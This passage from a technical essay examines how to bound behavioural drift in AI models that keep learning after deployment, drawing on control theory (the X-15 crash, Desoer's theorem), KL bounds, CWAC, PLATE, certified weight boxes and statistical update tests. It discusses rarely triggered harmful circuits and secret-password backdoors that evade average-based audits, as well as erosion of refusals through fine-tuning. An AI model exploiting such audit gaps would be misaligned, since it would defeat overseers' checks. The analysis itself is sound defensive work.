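with G standing for the response of the rest of the loop at frequency ω. At that size and frequency, a signal goes once around the loop and comes back unchanged, so the oscillation sustains itself. Solving the equation shows where limit cycles can occur, while a simulation shows one only if somebody tries the right conditions. The sandbox histories that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for learning systems have the same weakness as simulation, and there is no comparable equation for a language model that would make up for it.

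### Rerunning the accident with two controllers

Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data from the crash, so they took the order of events from the radio transcript. They built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96, with a simple control program in place of the pilot. To represent the electrical disturbance, they made the right wing's control surface 80% less effective 80 seconds into the flight.

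The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15°, left its planned path near the peak altitude and went into a spinning dive. The controller also went into a limit cycle. A plot in Dydek (2007), *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, the master's thesis behind the paper, shows persistent oscillations at the gain computer's input, which stopped it from adjusting the gain correctly. The formula for y suggests one way this could happen. An oscillating signal's magnitude falls below the threshold during part of every swing, so the gain computer may keep raising the gain again after lowering it.

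This match calls for caution because Adams recovered from his spin and the simulated aircraft never did, so its limit cycle occurred in a different kind of motion. The model may also have been inaccurate by then. The oscillations in the thesis occur between 250 and 275 seconds, and according to the conference paper, the model probably stops being accurate at some point between 250 and 300 seconds. The simulation identifies a fault that could have produced much of the accident, but it does not establish that the fault did so.

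The researchers then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It starts from a set of conventional controllers, each suited to a different flight condition, and adds an adaptive correction that brings the aircraft's behaviour back towards what those controllers would achieve on an undamaged aircraft. It also accounts for how far the control surfaces can move, so it does not adapt to errors that arise only because a surface has reached its limit. After the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

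From one simulated failure, the paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. That is too little evidence for so broad a claim. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptation rule, and the program that stood in for Adams had no misleading instrument to read. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more cautious, analyzing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

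NASA continued to develop adaptive control. For its Space Launch System rocket, it kept a conventional fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part that makes the controller more responsive when the rocket strays too far from its commanded motion, and less responsive when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. A controller that never adapts also has risks, and one reason for this work was a review of launch-vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002. It suggested that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction.

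### Stable at every moment, unstable in motion

Dydek's thesis also describes a general problem with testing adaptive controllers. Once the gains have settled, engineers can calculate with standard methods how much extra gain or delay the system will tolerate. These methods don't apply while the gains are still changing, which often happens during a demanding manoeuvre, when the pilot most needs the controller to work. Testing the controller at each gain separately doesn't solve the problem, as a small mathematical example shows.

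Consider a system whose state x is a pair of numbers, such as an aircraft's deviations from the intended pitch angle and pitch rate. The state changes according to

$$x'(t) = A(t)\,x(t)$$

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and A(t) is a matrix that may itself change with time. Stability here means that x shrinks towards zero. If A is constant, its eigenvalues (numbers that give the growth rates of the system's basic patterns of motion) settle the question. The system is stable if they all have negative real parts.

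A famous example from Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*, uses

$$A(t)=\begin{pmatrix}-1+1.5\cos^2 t & 1-1.5\sin t\cos t\\ -1-1.5\sin t\cos t & -1+1.5\sin^2 t\end{pmatrix}$$

For every t, the diagonal entries add up to −1/2 and the determinant is 1/2. The eigenvalues are therefore the solutions of λ² + λ/2 + 1/2 = 0, which are (−1 ± i√7)/4. Their real part is always −1/4. If someone froze the matrix at any moment, the state would die away. But when the matrix moves, one solution is

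$$x(t)=e^{t/2}\begin{pmatrix}-\cos t\\ \sin t\end{pmatrix}$$

The state's length is e^(t/2), which grows without limit. The matrix repeats every π units of time, and the state becomes about 4.8 times as long with each cycle.

Splitting the matrix into three parts shows why. The first part shrinks the state at a rate of 1 in every direction. The second rotates it clockwise at one radian per unit of time. The third stretches it at a rate of 1.5 along the direction (cos t, −sin t), so the state grows at a net rate of 0.5 along that direction. In a frozen system, the rotation soon carries the state out of the growth direction and into directions where it shrinks. In the moving system, the growth direction turns clockwise at the same rate as the state, so a state that starts on it stays on it and keeps growing.

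Suppose the growth direction turns at speed ω instead of 1. The matrix then passes through the same snapshots, faster or slower. In a frame that turns with the growth direction, the system has a constant matrix with determinant (1 − ω)² − 1/2, and it is stable when this determinant is positive. At half speed the state still grows, but below a speed of about 0.29 the system is stable. It is also stable above about 1.71, where the growth direction turns too fast for the state to follow, and at any speed if the direction turns anticlockwise.

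An inspector who examined each of these matrices separately would have approved them all and could not have told which versions of the system were stable. The versions differ only in how fast and in which direction the matrix changes.

### Desoer's theorem

The threshold at 0.29 is an instance of a general result. Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, builds on an earlier proof by Rosenbrock that if every frozen system is stable and the matrix changes slowly enough, the moving system is stable too. Desoer added explicit limits on the speed. In its standard form, the theorem has three assumptions:

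- The size of the matrix, written ‖A(t)‖ and meaning the most it can stretch any vector, stays below some fixed number.
- The real parts of all eigenvalues stay below the same negative number −σ at all times, so the safety margin never shrinks to nothing.
- The rate of change of the matrix, ‖A′(t)‖, stays below a limit that depends on the first two quantities and on the number of variables.

The state then shrinks at least exponentially fast, apart from a possible temporary rise.

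The usual proof works by constructing a measure of distance from zero that takes the rotation into account. Ordinary length won't do, because even a stable frozen system can make the state longer for a while before it shrinks. For each moment, one can instead find a matrix P(t) that satisfies

$$A(t)^{\mathsf T}P(t)+P(t)A(t)=-I$$

where I is the identity matrix, and define V = xᵀP(t)x. If A is frozen, V falls steadily at the rate |x|². If A moves, P moves with it, which adds a second term:

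$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-|x|^2+x^{\mathsf T}P'(t)\,x$$

The first term is the progress the system makes towards zero. The second is the error from using a measure that is itself changing. Differentiating the equation for P shows that ‖P′‖ is at most 2‖P‖²‖A′‖. If p is the largest value that ‖P‖ ever takes, progress therefore outweighs error whenever

$$\lVert A'(t)\rVert<\frac{1}{2p^2}$$

In the example, p is about 7.3, and this inequality guarantees stability only for turning speeds below about 0.006. The true threshold is 47 times as high. A sharper argument could narrow the gap, but any limit on speed alone has to guard against the most harmful direction of change, so it will often forbid harmless changes.

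*Slowly varying discrete system xi+1=Aixi* (Desoer, 1970) gives a later version of the theorem for systems that move in steps. This version is more relevant to AI developers because they release updates one at a time. A frozen system of this kind is stable if its eigenvalues are less than 1 in magnitude, and the theorem limits how much the matrix may change from one step to the next.

### Applying the theory to neural networks

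The example shows that the speed of change can matter even if every checkpoint would pass an audit. Examining all 437 of Cursor's possible checkpoints in a quarter would be much better than examining one, but it would still test each as a frozen system.

This danger exists only if something persists from one version to the next, as the state x does in the mathematics. A chatbot that answers unrelated questions carries nothing over, so if every version answers safely, users get only safe answers, however quickly the versions change. But when an agent keeps a memory file or works on the same codebase for weeks, each version starts from what earlier versions left behind. For example, one version might write untidy workarounds but regularly clean them up, while the next copies the style of existing code but writes few workarounds of its own. Each might keep a codebase in order if it worked there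 long enough, but alternating them quickly might let the mess build up. The users are also part of the state, since their reactions to one version become training data for the next. None of the experiments in the earlier sections tested for such an effect, so for language models it remains a theoretical possibility.

A bigger obstacle is that Desoer's theorem assumes every snapshot is stable, by a margin that never disappears. An audit covers only one snapshot, and a rate bound only slows a model's drift into a dangerous region of its weights. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) proves a counterpart to Desoer's result: if some eigenvalues have positive real parts, and all stay clear of the boundary between growth and decay, then a slowly changing system has solutions that grow without limit. Slow change makes snapshots a better guide to the changing system, whether they are stable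 or unstable. Keeping them stable requires something else, such as an anchored bound or repeated audits.

The theorem also depends on linear dynamics and a known measure of stability, and a language model has neither. Engineers can calculate eigenvalues and the matrix P from A. No known calculation on a network's weights yields a number that guarantees safe behaviour, and a refusal rate is only an estimate from a sample of prompts. The size of a change in weights also doesn't reliably predict how much behaviour will change, as the rank-1 adapters that caused broad misalignment showed. Without a quantity like p, nobody can calculate a safe rate of change, so limits on how far a language model's outputs may move in one update have to rest on experiments.

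In the linear theory, A(t) also follows a schedule that does not depend on x. But a learning system's next weights depend on what happened when people used the current ones, just as the MH-96's gain depended on the aircraft's oscillations. So the developer can't know in advance how fast the system will change. A hard cap on the size of each update would at least set a maximum speed, regardless of the data.

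A cap on the rate of change can also do harm if it slows repairs. The MH-96's gain needed to fall quickly during the dive, and a rule that slowed all gain changes equally might have made matters worse. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a large, sudden change, and a strict cap would have forced the company to undo the damage in small steps. In the linear theory, a single jump does no lasting harm if the system then stays at a stable setting. A workable cap could therefore include an exception for returning to the audited checkpoint.

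## RL's Razor and limits on how far outputs may move

A developer who wants to limit drift but can't calculate a safe rate of change has to find out by experiment which kind of drift does damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several measures of change to see which best predicts forgetting. In its experiments, a measure of distance between outputs predicted forgetting much better than distance between weights. This supports limiting how far outputs may move, though later studies have found exceptions.

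### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outcomes. For an old model P and a new model Q, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. After an update, it refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. Then

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10}\approx 0.094-0.023=0.071$$

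The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Swapping the models in this example changes the result to 0.144, because the formula then weights each outcome by how often the new model produces it. Researchers call the old-to-new version forward KL and the new-to-old version reverse KL.

Total variation (TV) is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event. Here it is 0.09, because the refusal rate fell by nine percentage points.

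### What predicted forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce prepared answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the attempt succeeded, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

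RL's Razor measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Since settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Scores on these tests hardly changed as models learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

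Finding out why required many more training runs than are practical with large models, so the researchers built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. About 500 runs per method gave them enough data to compare predictors of forgetting. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

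| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Distance between activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Distance between weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

The researchers measured KL on the new task, so a developer could calculate it during training without the old data. In the language models, forward KL still had an R² of 0.71. But the table's comparison of KL with weights and activations comes from the small network, and the paper leaves open whether the KL result holds for the largest models.

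The title refers to the researchers' explanation that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it trains on the model's own attempts. Many different output distributions solve a new task equally well, and the researchers prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning finds the closest one. If the model already succeeds with probability s, the closest distribution that always succeeds is ln(1/s) nats away in reverse KL, or 0.69 nats when s is one half. The proof needs assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet, but an experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a small network on the digit labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

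Cursor wants to train on sessions from the current version of Composer, or one very close to it, which fits this account. We can infer little about refusals from this account alone, because none of the six benchmarks tests them.

### Exceptions

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on the task by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks, by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the task by 14.6 points, with no average loss on the others. Refreshing the training data with the model's own answers once per pass removed most of the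 forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. But the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in these experiments.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem. Higher KL divergence went with more forgetting for two models trained on one set of facts, but often with less forgetting on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so this is weak evidence against the rule, but it shows that the rule is not universal.

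The most serious challenge concerns which prompts to measure. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With the best standard reinforcement-learning method they tried, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 70.1% when tested on each task right after learning it, but 55.9% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 50.9%.

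Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task predicts forgetting only if the new and old tasks are similar. A small KL on prompts from an old task protects that task. In their experiments, penalizing KL on the current task made learning worse and did not reliably reduce forgetting. They say that Shenfeld and colleagues partly attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to such a penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

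This challenge matters for audits because the behaviour an auditor wants to preserve is usually unrelated to what the model is learning. A coding model could stay close to its old outputs on programming requests while its answers to questions about weapons changed. Unlike most of a model's original training data, the auditor's test prompts are available, so a developer could measure KL on them after every update. If the developer also trained the model to keep its answers to those prompts unchanged, the measurement would be weaker evidence about other prompts.

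The learning rate may matter as much as the choice between methods. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, and finds that forgetting depended largely on the learning rate. With a forward-KL objective, lowering the rate removed most of the forgetting with little harm to performance on the new task. That supports committing to a learning rate. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, although a lower rate also reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

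### From one update to thirty-three

Suppose a developer decides to limit KL on prompts where behaviour ought to stay the same. Pinsker's inequality turns the limit into a guarantee about probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

With a limit of 0.001 nats per update, TV is at most √0.0005, or about 0.022. So no single update can change the probability of any response, or any kind of response, to a given prompt by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

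Changes in probability can add up across updates. If each of n updates has a TV of at most δ, the last model has a TV of at most nδ from the first. At Cursor's maximum rate, 33 updates take just under a week. The bound on their combined TV is 33 × 0.0224, or about 0.74, which is too weak to be of much use.

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the change, so the real change may be smaller. For the model that starts by refusing 99% of the time, 33 updates at the limit, all in the worst direction, would lower the refusal rate to about 44%. The KL values of the updates would add up to only 0.033 nats, while the KL between the first and last models would be about 0.76 nats. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so a log that added up the KL of each update would greatly understate the drift.

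To keep the total TV to 0.05 over n updates, the limit per update has to be

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{per update}}\le 2\left(\frac{0.05}{n}\right)^2$$

For 33 updates, the limit on each update is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats, over 200 times stricter than 0.001. Under that limit, no update could change any response's probability by more than about 0.15 percentage points. For the 437 updates possible in a quarter, the limit would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

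An anchored bound limits the total change from the audited checkpoint, so small changes can't add up past the limit. With a limit of 0.005 nats, TV from the checkpoint stays within 0.05 after any number of updates, and the refusal rate in the example could fall from 99% to no lower than about 97.7%. A rate bound can still be useful alongside an anchored one, for instance to give monitors time to notice a change.

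An anchored bound also limits improvement. A model that solves a problem half the time could improve to at most about 55% on any prompt the bound covers. A developer who applied the bound to all prompts would have a model that could barely learn. The bound has to cover the behaviour the audit approved and leave out the tasks the model is supposed to get better at. Some requests, such as a question about a security flaw, fall into both groups.

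The developer also has to state whether the limit applies to each token or to each response. Luo and colleagues' version of the guarantee multiplies the average KL per token by response length. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token response could have a KL of 1 nat after a single update, which would put the ceiling on TV at 0.71.

### One prompt in a million

A developer can't calculate KL for every possible prompt, so in practice the limit applies to an average over a sample. That average can stay within the limit even if the model's outputs change completely on a few prompts.

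Suppose an update reverses the model's behaviour on one prompt in a million and leaves the rest unchanged. Averaged over all prompts, TV is one in a million, which is 50,000 times smaller than the 0.05 allowed above. The average KL is also small. If the refusal rate on that prompt falls from 99% to 1%, the KL is 4.5 nats there, but only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats averaged over all prompts. Even the strict limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats per update would allow this change in one step. The anchored limit of 0.005 nats would allow the same reversal on one prompt in 900.

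So a bound on the average cannot rule out a harmful circuit that is rarely active. Even if only one prompt in a million activated the circuit, a service that handled a billion requests a day would receive a thousand such prompts daily. An attacker who knew the prompt could also send it as often as they liked.

Applying the limit to the worst prompt instead of the average would close the gap, but only if testers could find that prompt. A tester would need about three million prompts drawn at random from normal use to have a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million prompt. Something like a secret password would be far rarer, and random sampling would almost certainly never find it.

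An anchored bound can't remove faults that the audit missed, either. If the audited checkpoint already contained a circuit that responded to a rare prompt, a model could keep the circuit and still have a KL of zero from that checkpoint.

### Weights, activations and outputs

An advantage of limiting weights is that the limit applies to every prompt at once, including those nobody has thought to test, because a model's output probabilities depend only on its weights once the prompt and sampling settings are fixed. But it is hard to know how large a change in outputs such a limit permits. In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that weights could move a long way without much forgetting, and that forgetting sometimes occurred after small movements.

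Luo and colleagues penalised further changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's final average from 55.9% to 67.3% and lowered its average immediately after learning by only 0.3 points. The choice of weights mattered, since protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

Limits on activations are a middle option between limits on weights and limits on outputs. Measuring activations can reveal a change inside the network before it affects the answers, but the result, as with outputs, depends on which prompts are used.

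Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a developer has to limit both weights and activations. (This is a different group from the one that described safety basins.) Consider one layer with weights W and incoming activations h. If fine-tuning changes them by ΔW and Δh, the layer's output y changes by approximately

$$\Delta y\approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\bigl(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\bigr)$$

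Here f is the layer's activation function, f′ is its slope, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the subscript 0 marks values before fine-tuning. Limiting ΔW does not limit the term with Δh, so the layer can still behave differently because its input has changed. If Δh is limited only on a set of reference prompts, ΔW can still cause harmful changes on other prompts.

The second half of the argument is sound, but the first needs a qualification. For a given prompt, the activations entering a layer change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so a tight enough limit on all the weights would also limit the activations. Most methods, including the one in the paper, restrict only some weights or some directions of change, and the argument applies to them.

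That method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), has two parts. The first modifies each update to certain weight matrices so that it hardly affects their output on harmful prompts that the original model refused. The second uses a sparse autoencoder to find 100 internal features linked to refusals and penalises changes in them. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, to classify film reviews, classify news and solve maths problems. They then measured how often a classifier flagged the models' answers to harmful prompts as unsafe.

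The table gives this unsafe share, then accuracy on the new tasks, both in per cent and averaged over the three tasks. Two of the paper's averages do not match its individual task results, so all the figures here are averages recalculated from those results.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 / 82.8 | 14.5 / 80.1 | 19.6 / 82.9 | 12.8 / 84.4 |
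| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 / 84.4 | 17.1 / 81.0 | 19.7 / 80.5 | 10.9 / 85.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 / 83.9 | 19.2 / 82.2 | 31.9 / 82.2 | 23.8 / 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 / 85.0 | 17.0 / 82.8 | 20.0 / 82.5 | 10.1 / 87.7 |

Each constraint alone removed more than half of the unsafe answers. Limiting weights alone lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. Using both constraints gave the lowest share of unsafe answers for three models, but for Mistral-7B the weight constraint worked better alone. The results therefore support combining the two but do not show that the combination is always necessary. Unexpectedly, models with both constraints also learned the new tasks better than models with neither, and the paper does not isolate the cause.

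These results don't include the models before fine-tuning, which would be the more important comparison for an audit. An unsafe share of 10% is far lower than 49%, but it may still be much higher than the share in the model an auditor approved.

The learning rate still matters under these constraints. When Peng and colleagues raised it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ in a separate test, the unsafe share rose from 35% to 68% with CWAC and from 53% to 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who committed to using CWAC but could still change the learning rate would therefore be promising very little.

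CWAC was more robust to bad data. When harmful examples made up 5% of the film-review training set, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 10.5% of the time with CWAC and 72.7% without it. At 50% harmful examples, the figures were 30.8% and 82.0%. User feedback is likely to contain some harmful material, so this robustness would be valuable in a product that learns in use. However, the paper mainly tests whether models refuse explicit harmful requests, and it says that subtler attacks need further study.

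### PLATE: keeping changes away from old behaviour

CWAC needs a collection of harmful prompts to show it which behaviour to protect. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, describes a method that uses no old data and works out from the weights alone where a model can change with little effect on what it already does. Like LoRA, it adds a matrix product to the original weights:

$$\Delta W=B\,A\,Q^{\mathsf T}$$

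The method calculates B and Q before training and then freezes them, so training can change only A. Q restricts the update to input directions that the existing weights use little, and B restricts it to units that largely duplicate others. The limit on direction therefore holds for any value of A.

Cosentino also derives how much a model can forget under such a restriction. Let S be the set of permitted updates and ρ the maximum size of the total change in weights, which a developer can cap in part through the learning settings. Let ε(S) be the largest change in outputs on the old data, to a first approximation, that an update of size 1 within S can cause. For small ρ, the largest possible increase F in the model's error on old data satisfies

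$$F_{\max}\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,\varepsilon(S)^2\rho^2+O(\rho^3)$$

where β measures how sharply the error responds to the outputs. The last term stands for corrections that shrink faster than the first as ρ gets smaller. A matching result, with additional assumptions, gives a floor: if ε(S) is above zero, some permitted update increases the error by an amount proportional to ε(S)²ρ². Imperfect protection can therefore reduce forgetting but not rule it out. To put a number on either result, a developer would need the old data, which the method is meant to do without.

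In the experiments, PLATE preserved earlier abilities much better than LoRA. After training on reasoning examples, Qwen2.5-7B gained about 13 percentage points on mathematics with either method, but its score for following instructions fell by about 16 points with LoRA and hardly changed with PLATE. In a small network that learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, full fine-tuning lost about 26% of its accuracy on the first set, LoRA lost 7% to 9%, and PLATE lost 1.85%. PLATE still reached 98.3% accuracy on the second set. Its restriction can also hinder new learning, since OLMo-2-7B learned to follow instructions better with LoRA when only a small number of weights were trainable.

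In another experiment, Cosentino measured drift in outputs directly by training Qwen2.5-3B on Middle English and calculating the KL on modern English text from Wikipedia. With 3.4 million trainable weights, PLATE's drift was about 0.24 nats per token. LoRA's was 3 to 10 times as large, even with more trainable weights. Replacing Q with random directions raised PLATE's drift two- to threefold, so the choice of directions accounted for much of PLATE's low drift.

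Middle English is a drastic change of subject, but 0.24 nats is 48 times the anchored limit of 0.005, and it is an average per token rather than per response. A method can cause far less forgetting than other methods and still far exceed a limit strict enough to preserve an audit result.

PLATE's main experiments do not test refusals either. PLATE confines changes to input directions that the existing weights use little, which may be directions that ordinary text seldom activates. This keeps average drift low, but in principle an unusual prompt could activate those directions strongly and get a very different answer. CWAC's weight constraint has a similar weakness, because it permits changes in directions that its own collection of harmful prompts hardly activates. Neither paper tests for this. A tester who measured only average drift would be least likely to notice changes in the directions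 where these methods allow them.

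## Certified parameter regions and statistical tests for accepting an update

The limits in the previous section restrict how much a model may change, but they don't guarantee how it will behave afterward. A developer who wants such a guarantee can try to keep the weights inside a region where a stated requirement provably holds, or test every new version and release it only if the evidence is strong enough. So far, the first approach works only for very small networks, and the second needs a great many test cases.

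### A box of weights with a proven minimum

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weight settings that includes the current weights and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta',x,y)\bigr]\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\theta'\text{ in }T$$

Here φ measures the error of a model with weights θ′ on input x with correct answer y, 𝔼 is the average over a stated distribution of cases, and δ is the largest average error allowed. For a minimum accuracy of 90%, φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is 0.1. The method searches for the largest region it can find, because a region containing only the current weights would be valid but would leave the model unable to learn.

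Searching through regions of every shape would be intractable, so the researchers use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. They check a box with interval bound propagation, which sends ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if a unit receives an input of 2 through a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, its value lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer's calculation starts from that range. The last layer gives a lower bound on the right answer's score and an upper bound on each wrong answer's score. If the lower bound is higher than all the upper bounds, every model in the box gets that case right.

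The calculation never misses a failure on a case it checks, but the ranges it gives can be too wide. For example, if a later unit subtracted the value above from itself, the true result would be zero, but interval arithmetic would give a range from −0.4 to 0.4 because it treats the two uses of the value as unrelated. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

A program searches for a large box by widening the intervals, with a penalty that rises whenever the worst-case error exceeds δ. Because the search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, a final calculation checks whether the finished box meets the real requirement.

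The model can then keep learning by projected gradient descent. After each training step, the program moves every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest limit. If a weight may vary between 0.2 and 0.5 and a step moves it to 0.56, the program resets it to 0.5. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer computes a box for each and keeps the weights in the overlap.

This is an anchored bound whose size comes from a requirement on behaviour. It needs no assumptions about the new data or the learning procedure. The requirement would still hold if an attacker wrote all the feedback or the developer doubled the learning rate, as long as the weights stayed in the box. The developer would therefore not have to commit to any adaptation hyperparameters for this guarantee. An auditor with access to the weights would only have to check that each one lies within its limits.

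### What the certificate covers

The largest network in which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, with tens of thousands of weights at most. It learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. It was competitive in accuracy with several standard methods for reducing forgetting, none of which offers a guarantee. But in the harder versions of the task, every method became less accurate as the number of digits grew.

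The experiments with larger models certified only a small part trained on top of a frozen network. For photographs, the researchers trained a ResNet18 network on the first task and then froze everything except the final classifier. For hate speech and for sentiment in several languages, they trained one linear layer on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from commercial language models, which they left unchanged. The certified minimum accuracy on the old task was often substantial, and accuracy on new tasks was sometimes as good as with a method that offers no guarantee. Such a certificate is useful for a content filter, but it does not cover a chatbot's refusals.

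Depth is the main obstacle to extending this approach. Intervals in the early layers pass through the whole network and widen the final range most, so the search tends to allow those layers' parameters almost no change. In a deep network, the early layers can be effectively frozen, with only the last layers still able to learn.

Even in the small network, the largest box was not the most useful, because the search tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly mattered and leave the important ones little room to change. In one test on the digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to identify the weights it would need and left room for those to change, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. A developer whose model learns from users has no sample of next month's feedback,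 but last month's might be a reasonable substitute.

Computing time was modest at this scale. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method, including 13 seconds to find the box, and 16 seconds without it.

The guarantee also depends on a sample, because nobody can average over every possible case. For errors scored between 0 and 1, a sample of N independent cases requires a safety margin of

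$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where β is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 cases and β at 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% needs a worst-case accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. The cases must have played no part in choosing the box. Because each worst-case score already applies to every model in the box, the margin stays the same however many updates follow.

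The certificate applies only to the stated requirement and distribution of cases. A classifier that keeps 90% accuracy on English comments may change completely on other kinds of comments. It may also make all its permitted errors on comments about one group of people. Like any anchored bound, the certificate can also leave in place faults that the audit missed.

### Accept, reject or defer

Without a certified region, the developer has to decide whether to accept each update separately. A common rule for self-improving agents is to accept any change that raises the score on a fixed set of test cases. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that an average of 45.59% of the changes accepted under this rule made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% under their statistical test. These were changes to prompts, tools and other software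 around the model, but the same problem would arise with changes to its weights.

*SAGE* (2026) points out that a program that tries many changes and keeps the highest scorer tends to pick changes whose scores are too high by chance. In an experiment from *PACE* (2026) with a small Qwen model, the simple rule accepted about 15 changes, and the agent's accuracy on held-out questions fell below where it had started, even though no harmful data were involved. Composer's gate lets an update through if evaluations show no significant regression, so it too is only as reliable as its significance test.

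*When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for robots that keep learning. The developer first chooses a candidate using any available old data and simulations. Before collecting new evidence, the developer fixes the candidate, the tasks to check, the older versions to compare it with, the number of trials, the permitted error rate, the smallest acceptable gain on the new task, and the largest acceptable loss on each old one. The candidate and the older version then attempt the same fresh situations in paired trials.

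Let p₊ be the probability that the candidate succeeds where the older version fails, and p₋ the probability of the reverse. The trials give a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for each. The true change in the success rate, p₊ − p₋, then lies between

$$L=\ell_+-u_-\qquad\text{and}\qquad U=u_+-\ell_-$$

The developer accepts the candidate if L meets the required minimum on every task, and rejects it if U falls below the minimum on any task. Otherwise the developer defers the decision and keeps the old version. Testing the candidate again requires fresh trials and a new share of the permitted error.

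The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the formula. Suppose there are three comparisons, the largest acceptable loss is five percentage points, and the total error is 5%. If the two versions never differ, a standard formula based only on the range of possible outcomes still requires 4,229 pairs per comparison to show that an old skill has survived. The formula above requires 117 because it takes into account that the versions never differed.

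Ma and Wu tested the procedure in a simple simulation in which a robot pushes objects in one step. The simulation started with two tasks and added eight more, one per update. The table gives averages over 32 runs, with at most 2,000 trials to check each update. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate met all the requirements but the rule adopted none that did.

| Rule | Updates accepted (%) | Opportunities missed (%) | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) |
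|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.0 | 100.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Train on the new task, always accept | 100.0 | 99.4 | 28.1 | 79.9 |
| Train on old and new tasks, always accept | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Range-based test | 0.0 | 100.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Paired test | 37.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

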